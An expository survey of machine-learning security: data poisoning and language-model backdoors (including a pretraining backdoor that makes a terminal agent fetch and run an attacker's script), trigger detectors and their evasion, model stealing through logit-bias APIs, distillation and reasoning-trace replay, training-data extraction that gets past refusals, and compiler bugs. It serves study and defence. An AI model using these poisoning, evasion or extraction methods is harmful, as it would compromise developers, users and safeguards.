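For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could do this. Large image datasets are often distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and legally risky. Each user of the list downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains have expired since the list was made, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures later users get from it. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, for $60.

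Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains for each dataset and served no images from them. In six months, they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of attempts. These attacks target particular pictures and use no trigger, so they are evidence about the cost of getting poisoned data into a training set more than about backdoors.

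A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, stops this attack if the dataset's maintainer publishes one for every image and users discard any image that doesn't match. This also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files, mostly because websites resize and re-encode pictures. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the maintainer indexed them.

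Wikipedia is vulnerable through the periodic snapshots that language-model developers use. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of articles could be poisoned this way, before accounting for limits on how fast one person can edit. They also looked for signs of the expired-domain attack in two datasets and found none.

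Most text for language models comes from the wider web, where developers filter heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed simulated spam comments through such a pipeline. Some 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

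0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which some 6,300 would have a comment section. A spammer with automated tools could manage that, although the calculation doesn't account for moderators who delete spam. Poisoned advertisements failed completely, because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

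### Two hundred and fifty documents

Graf and colleagues took the target of 250 from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. Earlier work had measured poison as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker has to write more poison.

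Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so larger models got proportionally more text. The other runs, all with the two smallest sizes, used half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each consisted of the start of an ordinary document, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

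Poisoning the training data with 100 documents didn't work, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, is nearly harmless. A user would notice it, and an attacker would gain little beyond disruption. Anthropic's own account of the study describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour as low-stakes. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor, a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But they didn't test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining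 (the long first stage on general text) survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harmful behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining text of three models, then trained each model on only clean data to work as an agent that writes terminal commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". The most effective poison documents stated this rule in plain prose, for instance in a note about a software update, rather than showing an agent following it. Such documents are also harder to filter out.

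The backdoor survived, and when 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests. A request counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked, so the average rate per attempt could be as low as 8%, which is still high for an attacker with many victims. The agent almost never produced the command without the trigger, and it did as well as an unpoisoned agent on normal tasks.

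But 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with another trigger, a rare string of characters. Cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced success over 32 attempts from 20.0% to 1.4%, in a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore applies to attacks that make a model produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few documents can make an agent run an attacker's code.

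It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one brand over another, found that larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the persistence of one simple backdoor through further training was 91% in a model with 0.5 billion weights and 4% in one with 1.5 billion. The attacks differ too much in design for these results to be extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

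Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found poison that works only after someone adds clean data, so counting the poisoned examples can also mislead. In an experiment from the full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone still answered in English. When the training set also included lists written for other users without the German instruction, the second model answered Michael in German and everyone else in English.

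Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link the German to the task. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the German, leaves the name as the only explanation for the German. They worked with small models and datasets built for the purpose. Even so, a company that tests a dataset by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with harmless data.

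### How detectors look for a trigger

A defender who receives a finished model usually doesn't have the training data. The best-known detector for this situation is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which relies on the backdoor being a shortcut. A small patch is enough to make a backdoored network classify any image as a speed limit sign, while doing the same to a clean network requires changing a large part of each image.

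For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that sends all images to that class. The patch has a pattern p and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

The program uses gradients and a set of clean images to minimise the average of L(θ, x′, t) plus a penalty proportional to the sum of m. The loss pushes every image towards class t, and the penalty keeps the patch small. Repeating this for each class gives one patch size per class.

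The defender then looks for a class whose patch is suspiciously small. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88, 90 and 94 pixels. The median is 81, and the median distance from it is 7. Multiplying 7 by 1.48 gives 10.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The 12-pixel patch is 69 below the median, so its score is 69/10.4, or 6.6. Neural Cleanse flags scores above 2. The flagged patch approximates the trigger, and the defender can use it to remove the backdoor, either by pruning the units it activates or by retraining on images that carry the patch with their correct labels.

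Reverse-engineering the trigger works if it is a small, fixed pattern that turns inputs of every class into one target class. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that this method misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture, which no small patch can reproduce. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes a backdoor that needs both the trigger and some harmless feature, such as glasses, in the same picture. Most detectors can miss it because they compare statistics class by class, and people with glasses appear in every class. Backdoors in language models are even harder to detect because there is no short list of possible outputs to try one at a time.

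STRIP, which Gao and colleagues also published in 2019, checks each input as it arrives and doesn't need the weights. The program blends the incoming image with, say, 100 different clean images, runs the network on every blend, and calculates the entropy of each prediction,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the classes. With ten classes, H is 0 if the network is certain and 3.3 if it considers all of them equally likely. Blending two ordinary photographs confuses the network, so H is high. A strong trigger still shows through the blend and the network keeps giving the attacker's answer, so H stays near zero. The defender measures the average H for clean images in advance and sets a threshold that only about 1% of them would fall below.

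STRIP therefore assumes that the trigger survives blending and works whatever else is in the picture. An attacker who knows this can train a backdoor that violates the assumption, for example by adding blended images that contain the trigger to the training set with their correct labels. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) notes that adaptive attacks easily suppress the difference STRIP measures. STRIP and other detectors also did poorly against *IU* (2026), an image backdoor with a nearly invisible trigger.

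### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient detector can exist for some backdoors, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The failures above might still only mean that current detectors aren't good enough.

One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. The attacker has a secret key that produces signatures and builds the matching verification procedure into the network. The network treats part of each input, such as the least significant digits of some values, as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can use the key to activate the backdoor on any input by making small changes to that part. Anyone else would have to forge a signature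 to find even one input that activates it. Someone who can only query the network cannot distinguish it from one without the backdoor.

Someone who can inspect the weights might still notice the verification procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also hid a backdoor from this kind of inspection in a simpler type of model, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a subtly different distribution, which only someone who knows a secret can tell from the right one. Nobody has extended this second proof to the large networks that companies deploy.

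Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't hide a backdoor this well. If a network trained on such examples recognises new triggers, it has learned the attacker's rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

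Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both did no better than chance. However, the argument relies on the defender having labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them is the main difficulty in practice. A malicious trainer can also plant a backdoor by means other than labels, so this result does not protect a company that downloads a model.

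### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can be impossible, a defender can try to make any backdoor useless without checking whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that this sometimes works, even against undetectable backdoors. Suppose the right answer f(x) is always a weighted sum of the inputs. Then for any r,

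f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The defender picks a random r, queries the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r varies widely enough, each query looks like a random input, and a trigger hidden in x almost never reaches the network intact. A network that is right on 99% of random inputs gets both queries right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The method works only when the right answers follow a mathematical pattern that lets the defender calculate the answer for x from the answers to random inputs, and nobody knows of such a pattern for photographs or emails.

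Practical methods of blind removal lack a proof. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes an early one, which prunes the units that contribute least to the network's normal task, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Others retrain the network on clean data. Against *IU*, three such methods mostly lowered the attack success rate by less than 5%. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by adding a fixed set of numbers to their internal values while they ran. Numbers derived from general questions worked no better than random ones, while those derived from the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger.

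Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, the model has to output a malicious command before it can be executed, so a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a request for human confirmation can stop it even though the backdoor stays in the weights. This protects against a command that downloads and runs a stranger's script, but it would do much less against a backdoor that makes a coding agent write subtly insecure code. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can plant that kind of backdoor.

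## Copying models and recovering training data through queries

An attacker can query a model to recover its weights, copy the skills that its developer paid to train, and sometimes extract training text. This may require only a customer account. Recovering a model from its compiled program requires different methods and a copy of the program.

### Solving for the weights

Extracting a very simple model takes only school algebra. If a service returns the output of the earlier unit, with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5, as a probability p, the attacker can undo the sigmoid by computing ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives the sum that went into it. An input of all zeros returns 0.622, which corresponds to a sum of 0.5, and this is the bias. Changing the first input to 1 returns 0.668, which corresponds to a sum of 0.7, so the first weight is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Two more queries give the other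 weights. A model of this type with n inputs takes n + 1 queries.

Florian Tramèr and others used such equations against commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They copied models hosted by BigML and Amazon, and wrote a separate algorithm that traces the branches of a decision tree. Services can return the label without the probability as a defence, but customers then can't tell a confident answer from a doubtful one, and an attacker can still train a copy on the labels. That takes up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

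Later researchers recovered whole ReLU networks, but only small ones. They changed an input slightly and measured how the output changed, which is impractical with a language model because its inputs are discrete tokens.

### The width of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started instead from the model's last layer. This layer receives a list of h numbers, the hidden state, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, the hidden width. The first LLaMA models, for instance, have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Tens of thousands of logits therefore depend on a few thousand numbers, so they cannot all vary independently.

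Suppose a model has four tokens and a hidden width of two, and an attacker collects the logits for three prompts.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Row C is twice row A plus row B. Any further prompt will also give a row that is a combination of A and B, because only two numbers feed the last layer. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank stays at 2 however many prompts the attacker adds, so the attacker can learn the width from it.

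In a real model, rounding errors mean that no row is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction, and looked for the point where they drop sharply to almost zero. They tested this on six open models, whose widths are public, and the estimated width was exact or off by one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

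The same data reveal most of the information about W. In the example, rows A and B together equal W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Queries can't determine that matrix, because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and the hidden states by its inverse leaves every logit unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a way to narrow down the matrix. Normalisation just before the last layer puts the hidden states on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, and fitting its shape leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

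No production service returned all its logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added the same large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was most likely without the bias. Softmax shifts all five logits by the same amount, so subtracting the bias and the unbiased token's log-probability from a biased token's log-probability gives the difference between their original logits. Each query therefore yields four logits relative to the unbiased token's.

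With OpenAI's permission, the researchers found the widths of two small production models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2, and recovered their last layers for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. They estimated that recovering the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and didn't do it.

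This attack recovers only a model's last layer, which in LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layer below it and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities raises the cost about tenfold. If the log-probabilities are hidden, an attacker can still search for the bias at which each token becomes the model's choice, and the best version of this search needs only 3.7 queries per logit. Removing the bias option would stop all these attacks, but developers use it to restrict what a model may write. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would require tracking them across all customers, because an attacker can open many accounts,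 and that record would itself be a privacy risk.

### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor that can copy a model's behaviour doesn't need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to produce them. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when competitors distil those models without permission.

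In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models but gave no figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and MiniMax for 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting another 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

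If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges total 13 billion tokens. That is little compared with the trillions used in pretraining, but a lot for the later stages that teach a model to write code or use tools, the skills Anthropic says MiniMax targeted.

Some campaigns tried to extract the model's reasoning, the working notes it produces before an answer. Providers hide these notes partly to hinder distillation. They send the notes encrypted to the customer's software, which returns them with the next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, an encrypted block from one conversation also worked in another, even under a different account. An attacker could therefore have a model write out the hidden notes from another conversation. Developers had also posted session logs online that included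 such blocks, without knowing what the blocks contained. The decoded blocks included 182 passwords or other credentials.

OpenAI saw this method in use in July 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days. The count had reached 15,000 users by the time OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July. The service decrypted the notes itself without checking that they belonged to the conversation, so the attack worked without breaking the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed this flaw.

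OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but, as Johnson points out, gave no technical evidence. In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), outside researchers made the same complaint about US claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. The advisory gets at least one date wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, eight months after R1. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless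 and distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use.

It is fairly well established that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, and the evidence doesn't come only from the companies that complain about it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that they do so in increasingly sophisticated ways. How much they gain is much less clear. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefit is very uneven. A developer with no training pipeline for a skill can improve enormously from a little borrowed data, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing text. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question and uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

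Limiting each account's requests does little to prevent this kind of copying. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Each prompt looks harmless on its own, so the company searches for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on the same request. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that its defences had reduced harvested data by 90% to 99%. The true reduction may be smaller, because a company can only count the extraction it recognises.

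These defenses can also harm honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 wrongly flagged requests per million, and notes that customers may have to pay for a blocked request. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers than the model gave in testing, without being told.

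### Recognising and reciting training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals that person's diagnosis.

Membership inference works because a model's loss is usually lower on records it has trained on. Some records are easy to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on them, so the better attacks compare the target model's loss on a record with the loss expected if it hadn't trained on that record. The attacker trains many similar models, half of them with the record and half without. Suppose the loss on the record averages 0.5 for models trained with it and 1.5 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both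 groups. If the target's loss is 0.6, and the losses follow normal distributions, that value is about 85 times as likely for a model that trained on the record as for one that didn't.

The method is weak against large language models. They are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so each text has little effect on the model. Hayes and colleagues tested the method at scale in 2025, on models with up to a billion weights. In realistic settings, it ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

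In verbatim extraction, the attacker gets the model to output training text word for word. A common test gives the model 50 tokens from a book and computes the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it falls quickly as they drop. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 reproduces the passage 61% of the time, but at 0.90 it does so only 0.5% of the time. A high probability for the whole passage is therefore hard to explain without memorisation. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce such passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the share was 0.13%.

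Anyone can run this test on open weights, but production models come with training and filters meant to stop them reciting books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four models from the first half of 2025. It gave each one a phrase from the start of a book to complete and, if that worked, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly and produced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after many randomly altered versions of the request. GPT-4.1 then stopped after about 4%, but Claude recited some books almost in full, so refusal training had made the text harder to extract without removing it from the weights.

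The defence that takes the least computing is to remove duplicates before training, which requires one large pass over the data and often improves the model. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, deduplication reduced the output of memorised text tenfold. Deduplication can't guarantee that a model won't reproduce text that appears only once, and a popular book is hard to deduplicate because thousands of web pages quote different parts of it.

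### Reconstructing data from gradients

Federated learning keeps the data on each participant's machine, but the updates sent to the server can still reveal that data. Suppose the unit above trains on one example with the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. It outputs 0.70, but the right answer is 1. With the usual loss, the gradient for the bias is the output minus the right answer, or −0.30. The gradient for each weight is the bias gradient times that weight's input, so the weight gradients are −0.15, −0.18 and −0.03. A server that receives all four gradients can recover the inputs exactly by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient.

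For deeper networks, Zhu, Liu and Han proposed a search in 2019. The server starts from random noise x′ and a guessed label y′, and adjusts both to

minimise ‖∇L(θ, x′, y′) − g‖²,

where g is the gradient it received. When the two gradients match, x′ often looks like the participant's picture. Averaging over a large batch makes this much harder, and Huang and colleagues showed in 2021 that some of the strongest attacks had assumed the server knew details, such as the labels, that it normally wouldn't. A dishonest server has other options. Fowl and colleagues had the server send out a modified network whose gradients keep individual examples apart even in a large batch.

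Encrypting the updates helps against an honest-but-curious server, but it also hides poisoned updates, so operators have to decide which attack is the greater risk.

### Differential privacy

One defence limits membership inference, verbatim extraction and gradient inversion together, with a proof. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

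P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy loss, not the size of a change to a picture, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Under this definition, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. The definition also caps membership inference. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the records that weren't in the training data can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of those that were. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the cap is too high to be useful, although actual attacks usually identify far fewer records than it allows.

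The standard method, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes the training step. The program computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, sums them and adds random noise in proportion to the length limit. The limit keeps any single example from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make. In federated learning, participants can add the noise before anything leaves their machines.

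Training with differential privacy produces a worse model and takes more computation. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights released in September 2025, was then the largest trained from scratch this way, with ε at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers only single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences does not get this protection.

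Unlike most checks a company can make on a model, a differential privacy guarantee still holds after deployment. Engineers can compile the weights, round them or compute anything else from them alone without weakening it. The guarantee lapses only if they use the private data again, for example to choose the rounding that works best on staff emails.

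## What a deep learning compiler does, and how it goes wrong

A compiler replaces the code that computes a model's outputs. Most tests of the model depend on those outputs, though a differential privacy guarantee does not. The company in the running example tested its model in eager execution, but its staff use the compiled version. The two versions usually agree closely but not exactly, and sometimes a bug makes them disagree badly.

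### From Python to machine code

PyTorch, a leading framework for neural networks, runs a model as an ordinary Python program. In eager execution, Python sends operations such as matrix multiplications to the GPU one at a time, as it reaches them. This makes models easy to debug, but PyTorch can't combine several operations into one because it has access to only one at a time. *PyTorch 2* (Ansel, Yang et al., 2024) describes torch.compile, a compiler released in March 2023 that combines operations without requiring developers to rewrite their models.

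Its first component, TorchDynamo, intercepts a function just before Python runs it. It reads the function's instructions and records the PyTorch operations as a graph, which shows what each operation computes and where its result goes.

Recording a program can give wrong results if the program performs different operations for different inputs. Suppose a function adds 1 to its inputs if more than one of them is non-zero, and otherwise subtracts 1. An older PyTorch tool, torch.jit.trace, ran such a function on an example and recorded the operations it performed. With the example (0, 0) it recorded only the subtraction, so for (1, 1) the recorded version returned (0, 0) instead of (2, 2).

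TorchDynamo has two protections against this. It stores each graph with guards, which are conditions for reusing it, such as the input having the same shape. On later calls it checks the guards, and if they fail it captures a new graph. When a decision depends on the input values, as in this example, it makes a graph break. As *PyGraph* (2025) explains, TorchDynamo then compiles the operations recorded so far, lets Python run the line with that decision, and resumes recording.

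The second component, TorchInductor, breaks complicated operations into simpler ones and fuses those that can run together. Suppose a model multiplies a million numbers by 2, adds 1 to each and applies a ReLU. In eager execution, each of the three steps reads a million numbers from GPU memory and writes a million back, which makes six million transfers in total. A fused version reads each number once, does all three steps and writes the result, which takes two million transfers. TorchInductor then writes the fused code in Triton, a language for GPU programs, or in C++ for CPUs. Another compiler turns that code into machine instructions.

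Ansel and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 2.27 times across more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100 GPU, but the gain varies widely between graphs. In *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026), it reached 8.21 times for a graph well suited to fusion and was small for others. Compiling could also take so long that a model had to run thousands of times before the time saved exceeded the compile time.

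TVM, an older compiler, starts from a fixed graph that developers have exported from their framework. It merges operations, searches for a fast way to arrange each one's loops and memory, and can produce a standalone program for an ordinary processor. Because the graph is fixed, TVM doesn't need to monitor a Python program or determine when to reuse a recording, but it also can't correct errors introduced during export. When Ansel and colleagues wrote, PyTorch's export to ONNX, a common graph format, still relied partly on torch.jit.trace.

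### Why the outputs change slightly

Computers round after almost every operation on fractions, so the order of additions can affect the result. In double precision, the 64-bit format Python uses, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The effect is larger in the 16-bit formats that neural networks often use. One of these, half precision, has no number between 2,048 and 2,050, so (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. GPUs add up long sums in pieces, so a compiler that divides a sum differently changes the order of the additions.

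Fusion also moves the points at which rounding happens. In a finished network, batch normalisation subtracts a fixed mean μ from a layer's output and multiplies the result by a fixed scale s. If the layer computes w · x, then

s · (w · x − μ) = (s · w) · x − s · μ.

A compiler can therefore calculate s · w and s · μ in advance and remove the normalisation step. The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently. Suppose μ is 0, w is 1.23, x is 4.56 and s is 0.789, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The original version computes w · x as 5.61 and multiplies by s to get 4.43. The fused version computes s · w as 0.970 and multiplies by x to get 4.42.

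Compiled code can be more accurate than eager execution. In eager execution, a half-precision model rounds to 16 bits every time an operation writes its result to memory, while fused code can keep more digits until the end. The PyTorch developer Edward Yang, quoted in *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*, wrote in 2024 that the compiler "does not guarantee exact bitwise equivalence with eager code" for this reason, and because it may choose another algorithm for multiplying matrices. Results also depend on the chip. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy*, some 16-bit matrix instructions on AMD's MI200 GPUs turn the smallest values into zero, while the 32-bit instructions keep them.

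These differences rarely change a classifier's prediction. If the largest logit is 3.2 and the next is 1.2, a change of 0.001 has no effect. If they are 3.2001 and 3.2000, the same change can reverse their order. In a language model, one changed token can also alter the rest of the reply, because the model continues from it. An attacker can deliberately create such near-ties so that even a compiler that has not been tampered with changes the model's output.

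Rounding also makes compilers harder to test. A tester has to accept small differences between outputs, and some of those differences may come from a bug.

### Silent bugs

Some compiler bugs cause errors much larger than rounding errors, without a crash or a warning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, searched two years of PyTorch's public bug reports, up to April 2025. Among the 2,542 reports that mentioned torch.compile, they found 116 confirmed bugs of this kind. Of the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the second year, 57 (19%) concerned wrong outputs from torch.compile. In one case, the language model OLMo failed to train properly.

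Li and colleagues then tested five existing tools for finding compiler bugs, using the 77 bugs they could reproduce on ordinary hardware and match to a fix. Most of the tools generate many small models, run each with and without compilation, and compare the outputs.

| Source of the bug | Confirmed bugs | Bugs used in the test | Bugs the tools caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing or reusing the graph | 23 | 15 | 0 |
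| Translating operations into code | 44 | 33 | 17 |
| Handling memory | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Precision, settings and outside libraries | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 116 | 77 | 26 |

Together the tools caught 33.8% of the bugs, and no single tool caught more than 12. They did best when one operation gave a wrong result for an unusual input.

One graph bug appeared only on the fifth run of a compiled model. The model held a list of six numbers, 2 to 7, and was supposed to return the next one each time it ran. After compilation it returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The guards had failed to track the model's internal counter, so the compiler reused an outdated graph. A tool that runs each compiled model only once would miss this bug, because the first output is correct.

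Most memory bugs involve two names for the same data. If a program changes the data under one name, the compiler has to know whether the value under the other name should change too. In one example, a model doubled its input to get (0, 2), copied the result, swapped the two numbers in the copy and added the copy to the original. The compiled model returned (4, 0) instead of the correct (2, 2), as if the swap had also changed the original.

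Li and colleagues built AlignGuard from their findings. It uses a language model to extract the pattern behind each known bug and work it into PyTorch's existing tests. AlignGuard found 23 new bugs, which suggests that many more remain. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority. The test behind the 33.8% figure included only bugs that someone had already noticed, reported and fixed, so the figure does not estimate the share of all silent bugs that the tools would catch. The compiler also keeps growing, and in 2026 PyTorch 2.13 added a prototype of a second way to generate fast GPU code, alongside Triton.

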